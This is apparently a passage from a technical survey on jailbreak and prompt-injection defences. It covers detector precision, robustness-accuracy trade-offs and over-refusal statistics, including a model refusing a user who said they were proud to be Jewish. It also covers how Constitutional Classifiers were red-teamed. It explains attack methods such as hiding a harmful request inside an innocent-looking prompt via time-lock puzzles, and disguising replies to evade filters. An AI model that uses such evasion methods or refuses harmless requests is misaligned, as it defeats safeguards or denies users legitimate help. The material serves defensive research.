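Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.5%. The detector catches 90 attacks but also flags about 50,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 1 in 500 flagged requests is an attack.

The share of flags that are right is called precision. Abbasi and colleagues calculate it as:

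precision = π · TPR / [π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR]

Here π is the share of inputs that are attacks, TPR is the share of attacks that the detector catches and FPR is its false positive rate. In the example, catching all 100 attacks would barely change the precision, because the 50,000 false alarms would remain. Reducing the false positive rate has a much larger effect:

| False positive rate | Harmless requests flagged | Attacks caught | Precision |
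|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 90 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

Test sets understate the share of flags that are false alarms because they contain far more attacks than real traffic does. In the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or other abnormal cases made up 16% to 86% of the samples. One detector they trained had an AUC of 0.879. On a test set that was about half attacks, roughly 80% of its flags would have been right. If only 2% of sessions were attacks, 7.6% of its flags would be right, or about 12 false alarms for each attack it caught.

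Precision also depended on the choice of harmless sessions. At the same 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they all resembled attacks. A report of precision should therefore include both the attack rate and a description of the harmless sessions.

Very low false positive rates are also hard to verify. If a detector flags none of n independent harmless inputs, the tester can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 3/n. A detector that flags none of 1,000 inputs could therefore still have a rate near 0.3%, which would produce about 30,000 false alarms in 10 million harmless requests. Showing that the rate is below 0.001% would take about 300,000 inputs with no false alarms.

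The harm from low precision depends on what happens to flagged requests. If the system blocks them all, 50,000 legitimate requests fail. If a person spends one minute reviewing each flagged request, the review takes more than 800 hours. A second automatic check may be practical because it examines only the 50,090 flagged requests. If it caught 90% of the attacks among them and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless requests, 81 attacks and about 500 harmless requests would still be flagged. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both react to the same suspicious words.

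## Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Several of the defences described so far made a system worse at ordinary work. PIGuard blocked harmless tool outputs, SecAlign lowered a model's scores and CaMeL left tasks unfinished. In tests by Howe and colleagues, however, adversarial training usually left classifiers as accurate as before. If such losses are unavoidable, a developer can only decide how much accuracy to give up, but if they come from today's methods, a better method could give the same robustness with smaller losses.

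### A task where the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for some tasks, no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. In their artificial example, the correct label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak clue is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η when the label is +1 and −η when the label is −1.

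Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues and η is 0.04. A single weak clue is almost useless, because its random variation is 25 times as large as the signal. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that relies on the strong clue.

Suppose an attacker can change every number by up to 0.08, which is twice η. This is far too little to turn +1 into −1, so the strong clue still works. But it can move the average of the weak clues from 0.04 to −0.04, which makes the accurate classifier wrong more than 99% of the time.

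Combining the two kinds of clue doesn't solve the problem. When the strong clue points to +1 and the weak clues point to −1, an unattacked input is nearly always a −1 case in which the strong clue is wrong, as it is in 5% of −1 cases. Under attack, 95% of +1 cases show the same pattern. The classifier can't distinguish the two situations, so it has to give the same answer in both. For every ordinary input it gets wrong by following the strong clue, it can get at most 19 attacked inputs right, since 95% is 19 times 5%.

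In general, if the strong clue is right with probability p and the classifier gets at most a share δ of ordinary inputs wrong, then:

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

In this task, with p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% benign accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The limit rises to 76% at 96% benign accuracy and to 95% at 95% benign accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong clue reaches the 95% limit.

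More training data would not remove the conflict, because it lies in the task itself, but the training method still matters. Tsipras and colleagues show that a standard linear classifier reaches more than 99% benign accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy with ordinary training. The same classifier reaches 95% on both when trained on worst-case inputs.

They also looked for this pattern in real images. On handwritten digits, an ordinary linear classifier gave some weight even to pixels that barely helped to identify the digit, while a robust one ignored them. Ordinary training on only the more informative pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels made it more accurate but less robust. With few training images, however, adversarial training improved benign accuracy, most clearly on the digits, and began to reduce it only as the training set grew.

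### Errors and near misses

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's failures under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Robust error is 1 minus robust accuracy. Natural error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right without an attack but wrong after some permitted change.

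For BERT on film reviews, natural error was 9.1%. TextFooler raised total error to 86.4%, so boundary error was at least 77.3%. Nearly all the failures were on reviews that BERT classified correctly before the attack, which left a lot of room to improve robustness without losing any benign accuracy. The formula holds for every classifier, so it doesn't by itself show that reducing one error increases the other.

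Zhang and colleagues give an example where robustness and accuracy conflict. Points lie on a line divided into narrow stripes with alternating labels, and the attacker can move a point by the width of one stripe. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no natural errors, but the attacker can flip every answer, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a robust error of only 50%.

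The always-positive classifier scores higher on robust accuracy here only because the attacker may move a point into the next stripe, which changes its correct label, much as rewriting a good review into a bad one would. The example is therefore better evidence that the threat model is badly chosen than that developers have to give up accuracy for robustness.

The team's training method, TRADES, minimises a loss with two terms. The first penalises wrong labels on ordinary inputs, and the second penalises the largest change in the classifier's output that a small change to the input can cause. The second term pushes the boundary between labels away from the data, and the developer sets its weight. TRADES reached about 57% robust accuracy in a setting where earlier defences had reached at most about 47%.

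### When a classifier can have both

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the trade-off is not inherent in real image classification. Their argument depends on the distance between classes. Suppose any two images with different labels are at least 2r apart, and the attacker can move an image by less than r. An altered photo of a cat is then less than r from the original and more than r from every photo of a dog. A classifier that picks the nearest class therefore labels every original and altered image correctly.

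They measured these distances in four standard image collections. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, the closest two training images with different labels were 0.212 apart, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. Attackers in such tests can usually change each pixel by at most 0.031, and the proof requires a distance of only twice that. The other three collections also met this requirement after they removed a few duplicate or very noisy images.

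The task Tsipras and colleagues invented lacks this separation. Its strong clue is sometimes wrong and its weak clues can take any value, so the same input can belong to either class. The two proofs are therefore compatible, and which one applies depends on whether permitted changes can make differently labelled inputs look the same.

A proof that a good classifier exists doesn't provide a way to train one. Building the classifier in the proof requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, while a real network learns from a sample. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had 93.8% benign accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack. After adversarial training, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. On its training images, however, the adversarially trained network was 99.8% accurate without an attack and about 93% accurate with one. Much of this accuracy and robustness did not carry over to new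 images.

Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it generalises better. On photos of house numbers, dropout raised a TRADES network's benign accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both rose, the original network was not at any unavoidable limit. But an ordinary network with dropout had 96.7% benign accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 the best robust network was still more than seven points behind an ordinary one. The experiments show that training methods cause at least part of the loss.

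The size of the network also mattered. On handwritten digits, raising the TRADES weight from 1 to 6 lowered a small network's benign accuracy from 99.3% to 97.5% and its accuracy under attack from 96.6% to 93.7%. In a larger network, the same change left benign accuracy at 99.6% and raised accuracy under attack from 98.1% to 98.7%.

### From images to text

Separation can be defined for text using word swaps instead of pixel distances. Two reviews with opposite labels are separated if no text is a permitted version of both. Suppose an attacker may replace either "superb" or "mediocre" with "decent". "A superb film" and "a mediocre film" can then both become "a decent film", and no classifier can give that sentence both labels. Every such overlap forces an error under attack, however well the classifier is trained.

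Jia and colleagues found chains of similar words, which make such overlaps plausible. They considered making a classifier treat all linked words as identical, which would have guaranteed robustness but erased the difference between "good" and "bad". However, a chain does not necessarily create an overlap, because their attacker may swap each word only once.

Their certificates also limit how common overlaps can be. Their best network had certificates for 74.2% of the test reviews. No text can be a permitted version of both a positive and a negative review in that group, because the network would have to give it two labels. Overlaps therefore can't explain most of the damage the same attack did to ordinary classifiers. The certified share was even higher with *SAFER*'s synonym table. So for swaps between close synonyms, text looks more like the separated images than like the task Tsipras and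 colleagues invented.

Jailbreaks are different because the attacker can write anything and the right response may depend on facts outside the text. A security engineer and a burglar can ask the same question about a lock in the same words. If the model should help one and refuse the other, a filter given only the question must treat one of them wrongly. Better training can't fix this, although information about who is asking might. The loss in benign accuracy depends on how often such questions come up and how the developer treats them, and neither theorem provides that information.

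### Hiding a request from a fast filter

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to study filters that screen prompts for a slower, more capable model and must let harmless prompts through. They prove that for some models no such filter can work, assuming that time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a long calculation that extra computers cannot speed up. One kind of puzzle repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. Starting from 2, with n = 77, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16.

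The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, and 2<sup>4</sup> is 16, the same answer. In a real puzzle, n is too large for anyone else to factor, so they have to do every squaring.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits, and the attacker uses them to generate an innocent-looking prompt. A language model normally picks each word at random according to its probability, but here the bits determine which word is picked. For example, a word with a one-in-four chance might appear when the next two bits are both 0. Even a statistical test can't distinguish the finished prompt from an ordinary harmless one.

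The target model reverses these steps. It recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, and without the answer it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Its catch rate can therefore be only negligibly higher than its false positive rate. To block 90% of the hidden requests, it would also have to block about 90% of the harmless prompts.

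Therefore, no general method can take any model and produce a fast prompt filter that is guaranteed to be both safe and usable. The theorem doesn't show that any existing chat model can be attacked this way, because Ball and colleagues designed the target model to look for hidden puzzles and solve them. They accept that this behaviour may seem contrived. The theorem also doesn't cover safety training of the model itself, or filters that are as slow as the model or can inspect its internals, and it doesn't quantify how much benign accuracy a practical filter must lose.

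Ball and colleagues still see the result as a warning, because attackers have exploited weaknesses that once seemed theoretical. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves took more than $60 million. Language models could face a milder version of the problem, since a large model may be able to decode a cipher that a small filter can't.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on a model's replies, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In that proof, though, the harm is hidden in a puzzle that no efficient filter can solve. A reply that openly explains how to build a bomb contains no such puzzle, and they acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their broader conclusion, that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, therefore goes further than the proofs, which rule out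 only a guarantee that covers every possible model and every kind of harm.

### What robust training has cost in practice

In early results for text classifiers, robustness sometimes came with lower benign accuracy and sometimes did not. The first row of the table is for the small network that Jia and colleagues certified in 2019. The other rows come from the 2021 comparison by Li and colleagues, who attacked BERT using TextFooler with tighter limits, so the accuracies under attack are not comparable between the two studies.

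| Training or defence | Task | Benign accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training | Film reviews | 89% → 81% | 7.9% → 75.0% |
| FreeLB++ | Film reviews | 92.1% → 93.2% | 10.3% → 45.3% |
| ASCC | Film reviews | 92.1% → 87.8% | 10.3% → 19.4% |
| FreeLB++ | News topics | 94.5% → 95.1% | 19.1% → 51.5% |
| RanMASK | News topics | 94.5% → 91.7% | 19.1% → 37.9% |

Certified training lowered benign accuracy by eight points, but for a different reason than adversarial training did on CIFAR-10. The film-review network reached only 86% accuracy on its own training reviews, below the ordinary network's accuracy on new reviews. Making it deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help. That is plausible, because training on the proof's loose ranges makes the network handle word vectors that belong to no real word.

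FreeLB++ improved both benign accuracy and accuracy under attack. During training, it shifts the numbers that represent each word in the direction that most increases the model's error, repeats this for several steps, and trains the model to answer correctly despite the shifts. An earlier version, FreeLB, kept these shifts very small. Li and colleagues removed the limit and took more steps, which exposed the model to a wider range of altered inputs. A defence that greatly reduces benign accuracy is not necessarily strong. ASCC lost more than four points of benign accuracy on film reviews and was still far less robust than FreeLB++.

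The steady benign accuracy that Howe and colleagues found may partly reflect their threat model. Their attacks only added text, so the classifier still had all the evidence in the original message. The team also checked a sample by hand to make sure the added text had not changed the correct label. Under those conditions, a classifier can become robust by learning to ignore irrelevant text, which needn't make it worse at classifying ordinary messages.

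Chat models have more abilities that robustness training could damage. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) compared latent adversarial training (LAT) with their own method, LPA. LAT disturbs a model's internal activations instead of its input and trains the model to respond correctly anyway. LPA uses the same technique but trains the model on 66 statements about personality instead of harmful requests. They also tested a version of LPA tuned for more robustness.

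| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Maths problems | Exam questions | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 40% | 15% | 24.4% | 46.4% | 6.3 |
| with LAT | 0% | 0% | 7.7% | 43.8% | 1.9 |
| with LPA | 34% | 11% | 24.3% | 46.4% | 6.2 |
| with LPA, tuned for robustness | 16% | 6% | 23.7% | 46.3% | 6.1 |
| Llama 3, original | 27% | 25% | 75.4% | 63.0% | 7.9 |
| with LAT | 0% | 2% | 45.8% | 61.3% | 7.6 |
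| with LPA | 0% | 3% | 73.7% | 61.4% | 7.3 |
| with LPA, tuned for robustness | 0% | 3% | 66.0% | 60.7% | 4.7 |

LAT stopped nearly every attack on Llama 2, but the model lost two-thirds of its score on maths problems and most of its ability to hold a conversation. Its score on multiple-choice exam questions fell by less than three points, so a developer who measured only that would have missed the damage. The damage to Llama 3 was less severe, although its maths score still fell by almost 30 points.

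The losses were much smaller with LPA, but on Llama 2 it also gave little protection. On Llama 3 its scores in the table look close to ideal, but they don't include refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful. On a set of these prompts, the LPA model refused 97.3% and the LAT model 99.6%. Le and colleagues present this as an advantage for LPA, but both rates are a serious problem. They were also comparing their own method with a competitor's, so a test by another team would be more convincing.

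### Comparing settings and comparing models

The two versions of LPA on Llama 3 show a trade-off between robustness and conversation score. With the version tuned for robustness, the success rate of plain harmful requests was 1% rather than 5%, and that of a tree-search attack was 3% rather than 6%, but the conversation score was 4.7 rather than 7.3. The tuning probably caused both changes, because the model and the method were the same.

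Even within one defence, benign accuracy and accuracy under attack don't always move in opposite directions. With FreeLB++, both improved as the number of steps increased to five. Between five and 30 steps, benign accuracy fell while accuracy under attack kept rising, and beyond 30 both fell. When Yang and colleagues raised the TRADES weight from 1 to 3 on a set of larger photos, benign accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.8% and accuracy under attack rose from 79.9% to 82.3%. Raising the weight to 6 reduced benign accuracy to 88.9% without improving accuracy under attack. A filter's threshold is simpler, since a stricter setting flags everything a looser one does and usually more.

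A comparison of different models measures something else. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models with fixed prompts from four benchmarks. They measured over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts a model refused, and harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe reply. The correlation between the two was −0.032, where −1 would mean that more over-refusal always went with less harmful compliance, and 0 means no linear relationship. These are some of the results on OR-Bench:

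| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused far more harmless prompts than Qwen and still gave many more unsafe replies, so a high refusal rate isn't evidence of safety. Although refusal rates and safety don't correlate across models, making Qwen stricter could still make it refuse more harmless prompts. Suppose a well-trained model can be set to refuse 2% of harmless prompts and comply with 8% of harmful ones, or to refuse 6% and comply with 2%. A poorly trained model can be set to 10% and 20%, or to 20% and 10%. Making either model stricter reduces harmful compliance but increases over-refusal. If the first developer chooses the looser setting and the second the stricter one, the second model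 refuses more harmless prompts and still complies with more harmful ones (10% against 8%), because the difference in training outweighs the difference in settings.

The correlation is also uncertain. With 21 models, its 95% range runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, and the true uncertainty is larger because several models come from the same family. Al Hasan and Biswas found that harmful compliance scores depended heavily on which model judged the replies, while over-refusal scores barely did. Their prompts were fixed, so the results don't cover iterative attacks.

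Averages can also hide how much more a safety measure affects some groups than others. On a benchmark of statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, nearly twice its overall rate of 8.6%. Another model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

The most prominent recent claim that robustness need not reduce accuracy comes from OpenAI, which trained GPT-5.6 using its attacking model, GPT-Red. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company as saying that its previous models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often on its hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections. According to Abinaya (2026), OpenAI also said that the model failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, kept its general capabilities and did not refuse excessively.

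This result is plausible because the training also rewarded defending models for finishing the user's task. It is also more relevant to current products than the experiments on Llama 2. But GPT-5.6 trained against GPT-Red, so a different attacker might succeed more often. And a new model usually differs from its predecessor in many ways, so it can match or beat the old one on every ordinary task even if the robust training made it perform worse than it otherwise would have. Measuring that effect would require a second GPT-5.6, trained in the same way but without GPT-Red.

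## Judging the two accuracies together

A developer who has measured both accuracies for several defences still has to choose between the defences. Each setting of a defence gives a pair of accuracies, called an operating point. One operating point dominates another if it is no worse on either accuracy and better on at least one.

Suppose defence A has 95% benign accuracy and 40% robust accuracy, B has 88% and 70%, and C has 93% and 35%. A is more accurate than C on both measures, so there is no reason to choose C unless it is cheaper or faster. A has higher benign accuracy than B but lower robust accuracy, so the two accuracies alone aren't enough to decide which of them is better.

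A finding that one defence dominates another is only as reliable as the attack used to measure their robustness. One of the image defences described earlier appeared to dominate another until researchers ran a stronger attack.

Sending half of all messages to A and half to B is not a useful compromise. An attacker whose message reaches B can resend it until it reaches A, so the mixture's robust accuracy is at most 40%, not the 55% average of the two defences. Its benign accuracy is 91.5%, so A dominates it.

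### Moving a threshold

A filter with an adjustable threshold has many operating points, which together form a curve. In this invented example, the filter blocks any prompt that scores above the threshold. The attacker revises each harmful request until the filter passes it and the model answers.

| Threshold | Benign accuracy | Robust accuracy, attacks saved from the 0.80 test | Robust accuracy, attack rerun |
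|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 97% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 94% | 92% | 45% |
| 0.20 | 82% | 99% | 62% |

Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 adds 15 points of robustness against a new search and loses three points of benign accuracy. Testing with the attacks saved from the search at 0.80 puts the gain in robustness at 62 points, which is too high. That search stopped as soon as a prompt worked, so most of the saved prompts score between 0.70 and 0.80, and a filter set to 0.50 blocks nearly all of them. A new search keeps revising its prompts until they score below 0.50. The saved attacks also suggest that there is little left to gain below 0.50, although a threshold of 0.20 would add another 17 points.

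Testers can safely include attacks that succeed at a strict setting in the results for looser ones. A prompt that gets past a threshold of 0.20 also gets past 0.50 and 0.80, so it counts as a success at all three. This works only if the threshold is the sole difference between the settings. A defence that alters the model itself may respond differently to the same prompt at each setting.

### Limiting the benign loss

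One way to choose a point on the curve is to set the largest acceptable loss in benign accuracy and take the most robust setting within that limit. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* to compare jailbreak defences on four open-weight models.

Their defence, CC-Delta, uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activations as tens of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. CC-Delta finds features that change when a jailbreak template surrounds a harmful request, and shifts them back while the model writes its reply. The developer can adjust the number of features and the size of the shift.

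Assogba and colleagues set limits, from 5% upwards, on how far any of three scores could fall. The scores covered exam questions, instruction following and fluency. For each limit, they chose the safest setting that stayed within it. They plotted the resulting curves for fixed attacks and for the iterative attack PAIR, with up to twenty rounds of revision. On all four models, CC-Delta had a better trade-off under PAIR than an older method that shifts the activations directly.

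This rule protects only the abilities that the developer measures. Stronger settings of CC-Delta mainly reduced instruction following and often left exam scores almost unchanged, so limiting only the loss in exam scores would have allowed much more damage to instruction following. None of the three scores measures refusals of harmless requests.

The limit on lost benign accuracy can also determine whether A or B is chosen. If an undefended model has 96% benign accuracy, a limit of five points selects A and a limit of ten selects B. Even the most robust setting within the limit may not be robust enough to use.

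### Testing usefulness first

Attacks are expensive to run, so a developer can save money by first discarding the defences that most reduce the quality of ordinary answers. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, grouped 15 defences and combinations of them by where they act in the system and how many defences they include. They then attacked only the four in each group that best preserved that quality.

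Ranking defences within groups can exclude one defence and admit a worse one. A chain of three changes to the prompt qualified with a 17.6% loss of answer quality, while a moderation filter on the model's replies did not qualify with a loss of 16.6%. RPO, the optimised safety instruction, qualified with a loss of 16.3% but then reduced attack success by only 2.2%.

Luo and Han recommend three combinations. These are their results on GPT-5.4-mini:

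| Combination | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five guard models and a safety reminder | 100.0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| Four guard models | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| Two guard models | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |

How the defences rank on usefulness depends heavily on the measure. The pair of guard models ranks last when usefulness is measured by answer quality, scored as a win rate against a reference model, but first by a wide margin when it is measured by refusals of XSTest's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts.

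The five-guard combination does better than the four-guard one on all three measures in the table, but it is slower. On another model, it added 2.16 seconds per reply, compared with 0.48 seconds for the four-guard combination. A developer who cares about delay can reasonably prefer four guards.

The recommendations rest on weaker evidence than this table. When Luo and Han selected the combinations, they measured attack success on two older models and answer quality on three others, so no model was tested for both. They also chose their five attacks because these worked against undefended models, and they acknowledge that they may have missed attacks aimed at particular defences.

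### Combining the scores

A single combined score always produces a ranking, even when neither defence dominates. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, use a weighted average. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who developed TRADES.)

score = λ × attack success rate + (1 − λ) × over-refusal rate

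A lower score is better, and λ is the weight on safety. They use 0.5 in their comparison and suggest 0.7 to 0.9 for high-risk uses such as healthcare. The table gives their results for Mistral-7B, with scores recalculated for two of the higher weights. NPO and RB are training methods designed to make the model safer.

| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal | Score, λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
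| No added defence | 46.06% | 13.51% | 29.8 | 36.3 | 42.8 |
| NPO | 5.33% | 68.31% | 36.8 | 24.2 | 11.6 |
| RB | 3.95% | 81.08% | 42.5 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| Circuit Breakers | 9.25% | 37.49% | 23.4 | 17.7 | 12.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 12.17% | 21.04% | 16.6 | 14.8 | 13.1 |

When the two accuracies are weighted equally, a model that answers nearly half of the attacks scores better than NPO and RB, which stop about 95% of them. With λ = 0.9, NPO comes first even though it refuses two-thirds of the harmless prompts, which were all chosen to look harmful, and Zhang and colleagues' method scores below all three rivals in the table. The ranking therefore depends as much on the weight as on the defences.

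A weighted average lets a very good result offset a terrible one, so with equal weights a model that refuses everything still scores 50%. The harmonic mean avoids this by averaging the reciprocals of the scores:

harmonic mean = n / (1/s<sub>1</sub> + 1/s<sub>2</sub> + … + 1/s<sub>n</sub>)

Here s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub> are the n scores. The harmonic mean approaches zero as any one of them does, so the model that refuses everything scores zero. The harmonic mean is 56% for A and 78% for B.

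*Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu, 2026) combines scores for safety, answering harmless requests and general ability by taking their harmonic mean. One of the paper's models, trained to resist misleading examples in its conversation history, scored 80.65 out of 100 on this measure. Yet under an attack called H-CoT, only 16% of the model's written reasoning and 38% of its final replies were safe.

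The overall score hides this because Zhou and colleagues take an ordinary average of all the safety results, which comes to 77.6, before they take the harmonic mean. A harmonic mean penalises imbalance between its inputs, but the ordinary average has removed the imbalance among the safety results. An attacker would choose H-CoT and ignore the attacks that the model resists. Using the 38% in place of the safety average would reduce the overall score to about 59.

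### Putting a price on each failure

B scores higher than A on both the ordinary average and the harmonic mean. Neither measure accounts for how often attacks occur or how much harm they do, but a cost calculation includes both factors.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and an attack succeeds whenever the defence handles it incorrectly. In 10,000 requests, A fails on 5% of the 9,999 ordinary ones, or about 500, and B fails on 12%, or about 1,200, so B causes about 700 more benign failures. The one attack succeeds with probability 0.6 against A and 0.3 against B, so B prevents 0.3 more attacks than A on average. Dividing 700 by 0.3 gives about 2,300, so B is better only if a successful attack does more than about 2,300 times as much harm as a benign failure.

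In general, with π as the share of requests that are attacks, the break-even point is:

cost ratio = [(1 − π) / π] × (benign accuracy lost / robust accuracy gained)

For A and B, the second part is 0.07/0.30, or about 0.23. The first part varies enormously with the attack share:

| Attack share | B is better if a successful attack costs more than |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 233,000 benign failures |
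| 1 in 10,000 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 100 | 23 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.1 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.23 |

If each benign failure costs a company 50 cents in lost business and support, the threshold at one attack in 10,000 is about $1,170. One jailbreak of a chatbot that recommends films will rarely cost the company that much, but a successful attack on an agent that can make payments could easily cost more.

If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a weighted average that gives the two error rates equal weight implies that a successful attack is 9,999 times as harmful as a benign failure. Giving the attack error rate a weight of λ = 0.9 raises that ratio to about 90,000. Equal weights treat the two failures as equally harmful only if half of all requests are attacks.

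The attack share should count attacks, not messages. If robust accuracy comes from a test that allowed 200 queries per goal, an attacker who sends 200 messages has made one attack. If one message in 10,000 comes from such attackers, there is only one attack per two million messages, and the break-even ratio rises to about 467,000.

The result also depends on how good the attack is. If a better search cut B's robust accuracy from 70% to 50% and left A's at 40%, the ratio at one attack in 10,000 would triple to about 7,000. Developers should repeat the calculation with pessimistic figures. The attack share may also change once criminals learn that a system is easy to break.

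Assigning the same penalty to every successful attack is hardest to justify for a jailbreak that works on almost any request, because one success leads to many others. Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers mainly to prevent such jailbreaks.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first generation in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The developers write a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses it to generate example prompts and replies, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One screens the user's input, and the other scores the reply as Claude writes it and can stop it partway.

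The paper's best-known results belong to different operating points:

| Version | Effect on ordinary traffic | Test of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, all four weapon types | About 44% refused | People attacking it for more than 3,000 hours |
| Improved version, all four weapon types | About 1.74% refused | Prompts saved from the prototype's test |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points | Automatically generated attacks |

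No system in the table both withstood the 3,000 hours of human attacks and achieved the 0.38% refusal figure. The prototype withstood the attacks but refused too many requests to be deployable. The chemical-weapons version refused few requests and needed 23.7% more computation, but it was tested against automated attacks using prepared techniques. It cut their success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

Sharma and colleagues chose that version's thresholds to catch the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives below set limits on two collections of prompts. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post published with the paper, the 0.38-point rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The rise amounts to 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could have been noticeably higher or close to zero.

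### What counts as a universal jailbreak

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a subject. They reason that making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert needs correct, specific help with nearly all of them. If each of ten answers independently had a 60% chance of being good enough, all ten would be only 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the same method works on nearly every question.

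In the prototype's test, 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Each answer had to contain at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave, as scored by a language model with a checklist. None of the 113 reports showed a universal jailbreak, one that succeeded on all ten questions, but nine succeeded on more than six, so the filters did let some harmful answers through.

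Grading by checklist was also imperfect. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports often earned points with very long answers or with questions reworded until they were nearly harmless. The results also depended on the choice of questions, since the defence failed on the hardest in only four reports and on the easiest in more than 30.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack an eight-question demo covering chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight questions, but Anthropic counted only one of their methods as universal and called another borderline. Counting everyone who got through all eight questions would have given four breaks instead of one.

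### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor, which Anthropic announced in January 2026. The old output filter read replies without the prompt, so attackers could have the model disguise its answer to make sense only alongside the prompt. They could also scatter a harmful request through a longer, innocent-looking text. The new "exchange classifier" reads the prompt and reply together.

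Such disguises also make the model's answers less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% under one of these attacks and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive worse advice.

To reduce the computing the defence needs, Cunningham and colleagues added a probe, a simple classifier that reads Claude's internal activations, which the model computes anyway. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the defence adds about 1% to computing, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

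In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from 0.38%, but the older figure is the increase in refusals when a chemical-weapons filter was tested on 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues also report 0.073% for their own version of the older design in its first week of use, and by that baseline the drop is about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer queries, 0.038% and 0.036%.

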